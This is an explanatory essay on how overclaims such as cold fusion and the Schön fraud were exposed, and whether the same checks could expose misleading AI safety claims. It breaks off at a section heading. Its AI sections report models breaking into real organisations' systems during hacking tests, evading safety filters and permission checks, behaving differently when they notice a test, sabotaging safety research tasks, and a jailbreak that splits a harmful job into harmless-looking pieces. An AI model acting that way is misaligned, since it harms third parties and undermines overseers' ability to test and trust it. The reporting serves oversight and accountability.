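# How Cold Fusion, the Schön Fraud and Theranos Were Exposed, and Whether the Same Checks Would Catch Misleading AI Safety Claims

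## What a misleading AI safety claim is, and four ways to expose one

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that a model does not pose a particular danger, that a safeguard works, or that the company followed a safety procedure. The claim is misleading if it is stronger than the evidence for it, whether through honest mistake, self-deception or fraud. The term "overclaim" covers all three cases.

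Several kinds of checks have exposed famous overclaims in other fields. Other laboratories failed to reproduce cold fusion in 1989, colleagues noticed repeated graphs in the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön's transistor papers in 2002, and from 2015 employees, a reporter and laboratory inspectors exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. The same checks may not work on AI companies. In 2026 the public learns about the dangers of the strongest models mainly from documents written by the companies that make them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments draw on public information and publicly available products. Such information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

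The most important of these documents is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The card is based on a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports that cover all its models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic defends its view of one danger, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, with eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.

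### One sentence from a system card

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for everybody, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. In the *System Card* (2026) for both, Anthropic wrote, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking of any such statement what exactly the claim is, what the company tested, and whether the two match.

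CB stands for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which has no numerical cutoff, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of catastrophic power.

Anthropic tested for this in several ways. Experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0; nobody gave it 4. In another exercise, teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.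 The company Dyno Therapeutics also helped to set two computer-scored tasks. In one, on predicting and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people on design and above the 90th on prediction. It passed Anthropic's threshold for "notable capability" on both tasks.

The results therefore conflict, and Anthropic gave the deciding weight to the experts' reports. It considered four weaknesses disqualifying: the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and misjudged how much technical detail a plan required. This reading is defensible because Anthropic regards the computer-scored tests as necessary but not sufficient, and a model can do well on a two-hour puzzle and still be a poor substitute for a weapons scientist.

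However, Anthropic gives inconsistent accounts of which model the experts used. In the summary of its findings, it states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that it used several versions, and that the experts generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" one, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. It clearly describes only the tasks set with Dyno as using the final version. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were somewhat worse in the earlier version, though it saw similar ones in the final model, and it accepts that the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence. If the mismatch had any effect, it made the final model look safer than it is.

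None of this shows that the sentence is false. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 the wider biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous Mythos model, so a mistake about the threshold would do less harm. But an outsider has no fixed standard for checking the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made this complaint about the next model in the series. He agreed that the new model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher score would have changed Anthropic's decision.

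### Five kinds of safety claim

The CB-2 sentence is a capability claim, which is a claim about what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. A capability claim can also be a warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

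Claims about behaviour concern what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic reported that when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company, it found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious acts or long-running deception. It did find the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Staged tests provide weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, because it may then behave unusually well. According to the card for Mythos 5.2, in 43% of the transcripts from one behavioural audit, Anthropic's tools linked such awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, highlighted the 43% figure and objected that Anthropic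 gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's conduct, or in which direction.

A third kind of claim is that a safeguard works. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, and a critical one would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks. The strength of such a claim depends on how hard people looked. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to find one and sent more than 6,500 requests. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic's claim still holds because the method was laborious and specific to each task, but it is a weaker claim than finding no jailbreak at all.

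Developers also claim that a model under test could not reach the outside world, and that somebody would have noticed if it had. One such assurance proved false in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes how Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

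The last kind of claim is about whether the company followed its own framework. After judging Astra to be Critical, OpenAI said that it had strengthened its protections against harmful hacking and tightened the isolation of similar models inside the company. Questioning the model cannot establish whether OpenAI took those steps or whether they satisfy its Preparedness Framework. Under California's SB 53, these can also be legal questions. Outside testers do not necessarily investigate them. METR, a research organisation that assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, noted that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

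### Replication, insiders, journalists and regulators

People outside a company can learn in four main ways that one of its claims is wrong.

Replication means independently repeating a test to see whether it gives the same result. It requires a description of the method and access to the thing tested. For AI, these requirements can conflict with good test design. Dyno's sequences are unpublished. This gives Anthropic confidence that Mythos 5.1 had not seen the answers in training, but it also prevents anyone else from rerunning the test without Dyno's help.

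Insider disclosure occurs when someone with inside knowledge tells managers, regulators, reporters or the public that a claim is false. It doesn't require access to the model, but it does require a person who knows and is willing to take the risk. Reporters usually depend on such people. They can rarely test a technical claim themselves, but they can find several sources, compare their accounts with documents and publish what a single employee could not establish. Regulators can do more than insiders or reporters if they have a power of inspection, meaning a legal right to enter, demand records or run their own tests without the company's consent. Without that power, they have to rely on much the same documents as everyone else.

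Exposing a claim involves three stages that people often treat as one. Suspicion is a reason to doubt the claim. Proof is evidence strong enough to convince people who have no reason to trust the doubter. Consequence is what follows, such as a correction, retraction, dismissal, fine or product withdrawal. Someone who raises a suspicion often cannot prove it, and proof does not guarantee that anyone will act.

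A dispute over AI research shows how suspicion of a claim can remain unresolved. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz recounts that in November 2026 METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because of that estimate, Mowshowitz rejected the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. Outsiders have reason to doubt the decision but can't settle the question, because METR's range includes values below and above a doubling, and Anthropic removed many of its own measurements from the public version of its August risk report as too sensitive.

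Another case from 2026 shows all three stages, although it concerned a model's behaviour rather than a false statement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI had its own records of the runs, so no one had to rely on someone else's account. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. Anthropic, citing recent disclosures about its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

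### How much an outsider can see

Many critics have only the documents, but these are enough to find contradictions, vague thresholds and changes from one system card to the next. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. The researchers concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

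Black-box access is the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Anyone with an account has it for a released model. It is the right kind of access for testing claims about safeguards, since the safeguards are supposed to protect the public version, but it can be nearly useless for testing claims about capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model in two forms, and organisations must apply for the less restricted one. With Fable 5.1, most interfaces passed any request flagged by the safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a member of the public trying to measure Fable 5.1's hacking skill would mostly have measured Opus 4.8's.

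Selected evaluators get more than this. AISI could test Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning during that time. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. So most of what METR relied on came from the company whose model it was assessing.

Deeper access would include the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), training records, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff the evaluator chooses. Checking claims about containment or about following a framework mostly requires this access, because the evidence consists of logs, settings and decisions. The same is true of most claims about internal models, which a developer runs for itself and never releases. Anthropic's August report covers two models that it has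 no plans to release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have such access routinely. They write that companies currently grant access to non-public material through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators' work with it.

### Error, selective reporting and fraud

People can make false claims that they believe, and this kind of error tends to leave a trail of corrections. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with an outside group, METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing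 else as serious. Companies correct smaller mistakes too. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a list of corrections, including some to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its GPT-6 Astra card, with a September 22 entry for updates to some of its alignment tests. Self-deception is also a kind of error, but it produces fewer corrections because the people best placed to find the mistake would prefer not to.

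Selective reporting misleads by leaving out results or playing them down, though every published number may be accurate. Playing down a result is the milder form, and readers can see it in the document itself. Anthropic's card included AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula objected that the finding appeared quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Complete omission is much harder to detect, partly because a missing test is not necessarily suspicious. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, and explained that recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. If a company silently drops a test because the result was bad, a reader may spot the gap by comparing successive cards, but only if an earlier card included the test. Otherwise the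 reader would need a list of every test the company ran, which only the company has.

Fraud adds knowledge and intent. Someone invents or alters data, or publishes a statement they know is untrue. The evidence for it is raw records that are missing or do not match the published figures, and messages or witnesses showing what people knew at the time. A failed replication does not provide this evidence, since a result can fail to replicate for many innocent reasons. Most audits would not be expected to provide it either. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits. Only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge that level not yet feasible.

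## Cold fusion, 1989: other laboratories could not repeat the result

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah said at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a small glass cell. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the sun, and physicists believed that getting useful energy from it required temperatures of millions of degrees. Within about six weeks, most physicists had rejected the claim because laboratories that tried the experiment did not find the radiation that fusion should produce, and most found no extra heat either.

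Nobody had to prove fraud to reject the cold fusion claim. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history sympathetic to cold fusion, quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who was responsible for investigating fraud allegations at Caltech. Goodstein thought both sides had made many mistakes, but honest ones.

### The cell and the claim

Fleischmann and Pons used a simple apparatus, a palladium rod inside a coil of platinum wire, immersed in heavy water with a dissolved lithium salt (*Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, Physics Today, June 1989). Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. An electric current splits the heavy water and drives deuterium into the palladium, which absorbs hydrogen readily. They believed that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

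Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat, meaning more heat than the electricity going in could explain. They said it exceeded 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours. After one trial they found the palladium rod melted and part of the apparatus destroyed. Cheves Walling, a chemist at Utah, told a magazine that burning all the hydrogen the rod could hold would release less heat than the pair had measured. They also reported neutrons and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen), which are both products of fusion.

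Pons and Fleischmann disclosed little about their method. The university held the press conference before their paper appeared, to protect patent claims, according to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024). The two men had also agreed to submit their findings on the same day as a competitor at Brigham Young University, but sent theirs early. Their paper came out in April and, as Messinger and colleagues point out, omitted or only sketched how they had prepared the palladium, loaded it with deuterium and calibrated the measurements.

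Other scientists had to guess how the Utah experiment was set up. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account in Caltech's own magazine, *Engineering & Science*, describes how two young chemists there began the day after the announcement with a newspaper story, some palladium wire and a $60 bottle of heavy water. They twice chose the wrong chemical to dissolve in the water before a much-faxed copy of the paper reached them about a week later. In April the group was at a geologist's furnace until three in the morning because of a false rumour that the palladium had to be cast. They copied the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale.

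### The missing neutrons

Deuterium nuclei normally fuse in two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV. One watt is about 6.2 × 10¹² MeV per second, and the average fusion releases 3.65 MeV, so a watt of fusion power takes about 1.7 × 10¹² fusions every second. About half of them release a neutron, so a cell producing one watt by fusion should emit nearly 10¹² neutrons a second.

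At 10 watts per cubic centimetre, the Utah cells should have emitted about 10¹³ neutrons a second from each cubic centimetre of palladium. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 10⁴, a billion times too few. David Kieda, a young physicist in the audience at the press conference, did a rough calculation of this kind that night. He recalled in KSL's *25 years ago a dream caught fire — and died* that he had realised the neutrons could have killed them.

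The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report by a US government panel, considered whether fusion might work differently inside palladium. If every fusion took the tritium route and none released a neutron directly, the fast-moving tritium nuclei would still strike the deuterium around them and produce about 10⁸ neutrons a second per watt, which is easy to detect. Deuterium can also fuse into helium-4 and a gamma ray (a high-energy form of light), but this is about ten million times rarer than the common routes. Some Utah chemists proposed that it dominated in palladium and that the metal absorbed the gamma ray's energy. Each watt would then still produce more than 10¹¹ helium atoms a second. Several laboratories had examined used rods for helium, and the panel knew of none that had reported any.

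Other laboratories could therefore test the claim without Utah's apparatus. Heat is hard to measure well and has many possible sources, but any cell that makes a watt by fusing deuterium must also make fusion products. A group that thought it had excess heat could put a neutron counter next to the cell. Groups with good counters could look for fusion far too weak to produce measurable heat. Caltech's nuclear physicists already had a counter about 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's for studying the reactions inside stars.

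### Testing the radiation and the heat

Richard Petrasso and colleagues at MIT used a published graph to challenge the Utah neutron claim. The Utah figure of 10⁴ neutrons came from gamma rays of about 2.2 MeV, which water gives off when it captures neutrons. The MIT group put a known neutron source in water and recorded the signal for comparison. The Utah peak was narrower than that type of detector can produce, and its energy scale was inconsistent. The government panel concluded that the supposed neutron signal was an artefact of the apparatus. At a meeting in Los Angeles in May, Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer had confidence in these measurements, but they stood by their claim of heat.

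The error in the radiation measurement did not show that the claim of excess heat was also wrong. New Energy Times' *On the Allegations of Fraud Against Pons and Fleischmann* accepts that the radiation measurement was wrong but complains that critics used this error to dismiss the heat as well. To test the heat claim, other groups had to examine the calorimetry, the method of working out how much heat a cell gives off.

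Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech made the most thorough check in the first weeks. Fleischmann and Pons inferred the heat from the temperature difference between the cell and a surrounding water bath, and relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid. The Caltech group put several thermometers in a copy of the cell and found that some parts were hotter than others despite the bubbles. A badly placed thermometer could therefore make a cell appear to produce excess heat, because a small error in temperature became a large error in calculated power. Lewis also worked backwards from the published figures and found that Fleischmann and Pons had calculated the most impressive ones, rather than measuring them, by assuming a cell voltage of 0.5 volts. Lewis thought the real voltage was about six times higher. The group's best attempt, with the right liquid and the same amount of palladium, ran for more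 than 450 hours without producing neutrons or gamma rays. Identical cells in the chemistry laboratory gave no excess heat.

The government panel also pointed out that most of these experiments could count some energy twice. Deuterium and oxygen gas bubbled out of the cell and carried energy away, so experimenters added a correction for the loss. If some of the gas recombined inside the cell, it released its energy there as heat, and the correction counted that energy again. Most of the claimed excesses were considerably smaller than the correction. Some laboratories avoided the problem by using closed cells that recombined all the gas, and most of these laboratories found no excess heat.

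At the Atomic Energy Research Establishment in Harwell, England, David Williams and colleagues tested rods, beads, ribbons and cast pieces of palladium. They ran 11 heavy-water cells for up to 33 days, along with 14 control cells that used ordinary water or replaced the palladium with platinum. They found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays. If an ordinary-water control seems to produce as much heat as a heavy-water cell, that points to a fault in the measurement. The panel's table of results listed no controls for the nine Utah cells.

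None of these groups had tested the original cells. *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons* (Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues, 1990) reports a test of those cells by a team from Pons's own university. The team placed gamma-ray detectors in Pons's laboratory and monitored the cells almost continuously for five weeks. The detectors could also reveal neutrons, because the several inches of water around each cell would slow most of them and give off gamma rays when it captured them. The team found no sign of fusion above limits that ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ watts, depending on the reaction. If the cells were producing even a thousandth of a watt of heat then, no known fusion reaction could have produced it. The result doesn't rule out fusion in earlier runs, and a believer could say the cells were not working during those five weeks.

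### False confirmations and the government panel

Early reports had seemed to support the Utah claim. A team at Georgia Tech reported detecting neutrons, then retracted the claim after discovering that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Other counters reacted to humidity or vibration. At Caltech, a Geiger counter registered radiation whenever one of the chemists stepped forward, because his watch had radium paint on its dial. Italian physicists at Frascati reported bursts of neutrons from titanium in pressurised deuterium gas, but they could not confirm the result and stopped running their electrical cells in July. *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989), by a collaboration between Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory, suggested that many of the neutrons others had detected came from cosmic rays. The collaboration ran its cells for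 up to two weeks and put their neutron output at about a millionth of what Fleischmann and Pons had reported.

Some of the positive heat results lasted longer. In published or submitted papers, the panel counted five groups with excess heat, including Utah's, and 13 without. Among internal reports and private communications, it counted 11 groups with heat or bursts of heat in some cells and 13 without. The totals were 16 with heat and 26 without, so a count alone would not have settled the matter. The lack of fusion products was more damaging because it applied to the successes as well. The panel found no case with enough fusion products to account for the heat. Its members also never saw a cell on their laboratory visits that was said to be producing excess heat at the time.

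The panel's draft report in July found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. In its final report in November, the panel recommended against special funding or new research centres, but favoured modest support for careful, cooperative experiments. It also admitted that it could not explain some sporadic bursts of heat. The co-chairman Norman Ramsey had secured a cautious preamble to the report by threatening to resign. It warned that the claims were difficult to disprove conclusively, because believers could say that any failed experiment had simply not worked for unknown reasons.

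The report mattered because public money was at stake. In the spring, the president of the University of Utah had suggested that Congress provide $25 million to $40 million for a cold fusion institute, Physics Today reported in December. The university spent $4.5 million on the institute in August, before the panel had finished and three months after most physicists had rejected the claim, according to Axios, which cites a 1990 report in New Scientist.

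### Why it took weeks rather than years

The turning point came on May 1, when the American Physical Society opened two special sessions in Baltimore. The society's *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989) reports that the nearly forty speakers offered "very little support" for the Utah experiment. By May 9, Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had looked for neutrons, protons, tritium, gamma rays, light and heat. Its *Summary of Cold Nuclear Fusion Experiments at ANL* (1989) reports that none of the laboratory's observations confirmed the claims.

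Low cost was one reason for the speed. The Caltech group paid $120 for a palladium rod, and many universities already had the power supplies and radiation counters. According to the panel, scientists around the world began trying the experiment within hours of the announcement, and those in the United States spent several tens of millions of dollars on this work. Their motives were strong and varied. Some hoped to share in the discovery, and one of the Caltech chemists recalled that the group believed in cold fusion "100 percent" for the first two weeks. The MIT critics included members of a centre for conventional fusion research, who had a professional interest in finding fault. All of these scientists could run the experiment without the University of Utah's permission, whereas an outsider who doubts a company's claim about an unreleased AI model has no comparable way to build a copy and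 test it.

The neutrons made the biggest difference because laboratories with different cells could all measure them. The heat claim could not be checked as quickly. Experts were still arguing about calorimetry in the autumn, and a few continued for decades.

### Was the field closed too early?

Huw Price, a philosopher of science at Cambridge and later Bonn, believes that scientists dismissed cold fusion too quickly. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) argues that a failure to replicate is only ever provisional, and that the field fell into a "reputation trap", in which anyone who takes a subject seriously loses standing. In *Gatekeeping*, Price, Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler go further and deny that most of the 1989 experiments were replications at all. In their view, a replication requires a complete protocol and matching materials and conditions, which nobody outside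 Utah had. Messinger and Metzler declare a stake in the question, as members of an MIT team in a US government programme on the subject.

Small experiments could have missed cold fusion even if it were real. Fleischmann and Pons reportedly said in 1989 that only 10–20% of their palladium rods gave excess heat. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma-Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1990) describes a pair of matched cells that ran for 10 days at MIT. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher sympathetic to the field, counts this as a test of one rod. If cold fusion were real and each rod independently had a 10–20% chance of working, a test of one rod would still fail 80–90% of the time. The chance that all 11 of Harwell's cells would fail is between 9% and 31%.

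However, the failures are stronger evidence when taken together. Six of the groups that found no heat reported how many cells they ran, about 50 in total. If one rod in ten works, the chance that all 50 would fail is about 0.5%, and if one in five works, it is far lower. This assumes that outsiders' rods were as good as Utah's, which Messinger and colleagues would dispute. They cite a French team that tried in the 1990s to copy the original experiment exactly and reported excess heat, rising to 150% when the cell boiled.

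The panel had looked for a missing ingredient and found none. Groups reporting heat had used palladium from many sources and a wide range of electric currents. Some needed very long runs, while others saw heat within hours. When they sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories mostly failed to confirm the effect. It is harder to blame outsiders' failures on a secret recipe when heat was reported under such different conditions and the successful groups' own equipment mostly did not produce it elsewhere.

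An unknown recipe also doesn't explain the missing radiation. A cell that produces a watt of excess heat by ordinary deuterium fusion must emit neutrons, however the palladium was prepared. Price can answer that the heat may come from an unknown nuclear process, and the theorist Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate, tried to work out what it might be. Neutron counts cannot rule out a process that leaves almost no detectable products. But this is a different claim from the one Fleischmann and Pons supported with neutron and tritium measurements in March 1989, and it rests almost entirely on the disputed heat measurements.

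Messinger and colleagues also argue that wrongly dismissing a source of clean, abundant energy would be a very great loss, so the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against cold fusion rather than for it. This is a reasonable argument for continuing some research, and the panel did favour modest support, but it does not make cold fusion more likely to be real. High stakes can also make weak evidence look better than it is. In a 2015 essay, Price wrote hopefully about the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi, who claimed to have a cold fusion reactor producing commercially useful heat, and thought that fraud or persistent error looked increasingly unlikely. Eleven years later, Price and his co-authors acknowledge that the field has yet to produce a device that is undeniably real.

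The complaint that ridicule did damage is more persuasive. In 1990 an editor at Nature wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended the affair sooner. By 1994, Goodstein observed, refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, and researchers in the field avoided criticising each other for fear of helping their enemies. Under those conditions, researchers were unlikely to uncover either a real effect or a persistent error. Outsiders who did look at the evidence disagreed about it. When the Department of Energy reviewed the subject again in 2004, a third of its 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions.

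### New experiments with palladium

Starting in 2015, Google funded about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and colleagues reported in Nature in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. But they thought the 1989 verdict might have been premature, because nobody had credibly created the conditions proponents considered necessary, such as very high concentrations of deuterium in the metal. Messinger and colleagues object that this team did not have a full protocol either.

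UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a different experiment that Berlinguette's laboratory tried next. The researchers fired deuterium ions at one side of a palladium foil, a method that physicists have used to produce fusion since the 1930s. An electrochemical cell, similar in principle to the one from 1989, pushed more deuterium into the other side. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%. In this experiment, the researchers detected and counted the neutrons. According to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), the machine produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it consumed.

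In July 2026, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026) reported a more surprising result, using much slower ions, at energies where fusion should almost disappear. In both palladium and titanium, the fusion rate stopped falling once the ion energy dropped below about 2,000 electronvolts. At the lowest energies, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei, though that prediction is so close to zero that the amount of fusion was still tiny. The finding weakens one of the 1989 panel's arguments, that nothing known about deuterium in solids suggested that metals such as palladium make fusion more likely. It does not revive the claim that fusion starts by itself in a jar of heavy water, because Karahadian and colleagues detected no fusion above the background level when they loaded the metal with deuterium but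 left the ion beam off.

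## The Schön fraud, 2002: colleagues noticed repeated graphs

On September 25, 2002, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone-equipment company Lucent Technologies, fired the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön for faking data. Schön had reported many discoveries about electronics made from carbon-based materials. Colleagues exposed him when they noticed that graphs of different experiments contained the same random errors. Other laboratories had spent about two years trying and failing to repeat his results, but those failures had not exposed him.

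### Transistors made of plastic and of single molecules

A transistor is an electrical switch. Schön worked on the field-effect transistor, in which a thin insulating layer separates a metal electrode, called the gate, from a semiconductor. A voltage on the gate draws electric charge to the surface of the semiconductor, which then conducts. Chips use silicon as the semiconductor, but Schön claimed to have made excellent transistors from organic crystals, which consist of carbon-based molecules and normally conduct badly.

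*Looking back on the Schön affair* (Natelson, 2018), a memoir by a physicist who was a junior researcher at Bell Labs from 1998 to 2000, describes Schön's later, more dramatic claims. In 2000, Schön reported that a strong enough gate voltage turned several organic crystals into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. One of them, made of the ball-shaped molecule carbon-60, supposedly superconducted at up to 52 kelvin (−221 °C). He also reported an electrically driven organic laser. In March 2001 he reported a superconducting plastic, polythiophene, and that autumn a transistor whose working part was a single layer of molecules. Weeks later he claimed to have detected the same transistor switching in individual molecules.

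*September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) explains that if organic materials could do all this, they might replace silicon. A transistor made of one molecule would also be about as small as a transistor could get. The journal Science included it in its "breakthrough of the year" for 2001, and there were rumours of a Nobel Prize.

Schön published more than 60 papers between January 2000 and June 2002, according to Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight*, or about one every two weeks. Garisto puts the rate in 2001 at one every eight days. Natelson points out that Schön had no technician, student or junior researcher to help him, and supposedly crossed the Atlantic to make part of each device.

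### Why two years of failures did not expose him

Schön's most striking claims depended on the insulating layer under the gate. A gate can draw at most n = ε₀κE/e charges to each unit of area, where κ describes how the insulator responds to an electric field, E is the strongest field it can withstand before it breaks down, and ε₀ and e are physical constants. Natelson calculates that silicon dioxide, the standard insulator, allows about 2 × 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre at best. Schön reported that polythiophene became superconducting at 2.6 × 10¹⁴, more than ten times as many.

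Schön said he used aluminium oxide, and by the same formula his layer would have had to withstand about 50 million volts per centimetre. Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was trying to reproduce the work, reached about 15 million, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). Other laboratories could not create the conditions in which the superconductivity was supposed to appear, so they could not show that it was absent. In 1989, by contrast, anyone with a neutron counter could look for cold fusion.

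Schön said he could make the layers because of a particular machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate. In May 2001 Natelson, by then at Rice University, wrote to ask for the method. Schön sent friendly technical advice that Natelson now believes was made up. Bertram Batlogg, the eminent physicist who had recruited Schön and coauthored many of his papers, told Natelson to ask again later. Schön and Batlogg never published a paper on the method.

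Failure to reproduce a result was also weak evidence in this field. The physicist David Goodstein, who had also commented on cold fusion, explained in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* (2002) that results depended heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepared the sample, so failing to see an effect in another sample could not prove cheating. According to Physics World, physicists thought Bell Labs succeeded where others failed because of Schön's ingenuity, Batlogg's experience and the quality of the crystals grown by their colleague Christian Kloc. Ramirez said that Schön had "magic hands".

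This excuse did not explain every failure. Natelson recalls that by March 2002 nobody had reproduced even the results that seemed not to need the special insulator. But people shared their failures mainly in conversation, at conferences and over lunch, and each group could assume that it was doing something wrong. When Natelson gave a talk that month on his own, much poorer, plastic transistors, Batlogg encouraged him and said he would get there soon. According to EBSCO's reference article on the case, Nature declined to publish a critical letter that Paul Solomon of IBM had written in November 2001.

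The failures were expensive. Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002) reported an estimate that 100 groups were working on Schön's results and that tens of millions of dollars had been spent trying to reproduce the main ones.

Schön also used criticism to improve his fakes. In comments on Natelson's blog post *Looking back at the Schön scandal* (2018), a reader quotes an example from *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), a book about the case by the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich. Harold Hwang, who worked in the next laboratory, warned Schön that a short circuit could look like superconductivity. Schön asked what would convince him, and Hwang described further experiments. Schön came back claiming to have done one, and published the result in Science. The historian of science David Kaiser notes in a review of the book for American Scientist (2009) that journal referees unintentionally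 helped in the same way, by listing the extra measurements that would persuade a sceptic, which Schön then supplied.

Managers at Bell Labs were seriously concerned from at least the summer of 2001, long before the scandal. The physicist Don Monroe, who later helped to investigate the case, read their emails and described them in *First look at internal Schön investigations* (2012). They pressed Schön to help others reproduce his insulating films before he announced anything new, but that autumn the same managers praised his molecular transistor in public. Cherry Murray, who directed research in the physical sciences, later said that management had put the problems down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. A former Bell Labs manager who commented on Natelson's post remembers that they also asked Schön to stop publishing for a while, and that he didn't.

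### The same noise in different experiments

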